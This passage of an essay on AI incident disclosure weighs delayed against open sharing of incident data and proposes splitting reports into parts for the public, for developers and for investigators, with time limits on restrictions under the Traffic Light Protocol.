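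Disclosure can also do direct harm. In the example of the six firms, suppose attackers learn a trick from the disclosure that costs each of the other five firms 3 before a fix is ready. Each of the five then saves only 1, and the group loses 5. Delaying disclosure is worthwhile in that case, but only until the fix is ready.

The case for sharing incident data openly is mostly about the people whom private sharing leaves out. Six developers can warn one another without warning any of the hospitals, shops and government agencies that use their models. Services Australia doesn't belong to a developers' forum, and neither do most independent researchers. Yet independent researchers found the activity on RubyGems before OpenAI had said anything about it. Hoefer argues that AI harms will be easier to deal with if everyone works from a shared factual record. A private channel can't provide that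 record, and outsiders can't check whether its members act on what they learn.

Much of this disagreement goes away if companies stop treating an incident report as a single document. US air accident investigators publish detailed reports and cockpit transcripts but never release the audio of a crew's last minutes. An AI company could divide its records in a similar way:

| Part of the record | Who should get it | When |
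|---|---|---|
| What happened, which system was involved and who was harmed | Those affected, then the public | Within days |
| The likely cause and a precaution | Other developers and deployers | As soon as it is useful, marked as provisional |
| A working attack | Developers whose models have the flaw | Immediately, with wider release only after a fix |
| Users' conversations and full logs | Investigators | On request, under supervision |

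Security teams already use labels to show how widely a document can be shared. Under the Traffic Light Protocol, a document marked red is only for its recipients, and one marked clear can go to anyone. NIST, NSA and CISA marked their October guidance clear. A company's lawyers may mark everything red. A sharing scheme could prevent that by setting a time limit on each restriction, say 90 days, after which the company must either release the information or explain to the other members why it is still dangerous.
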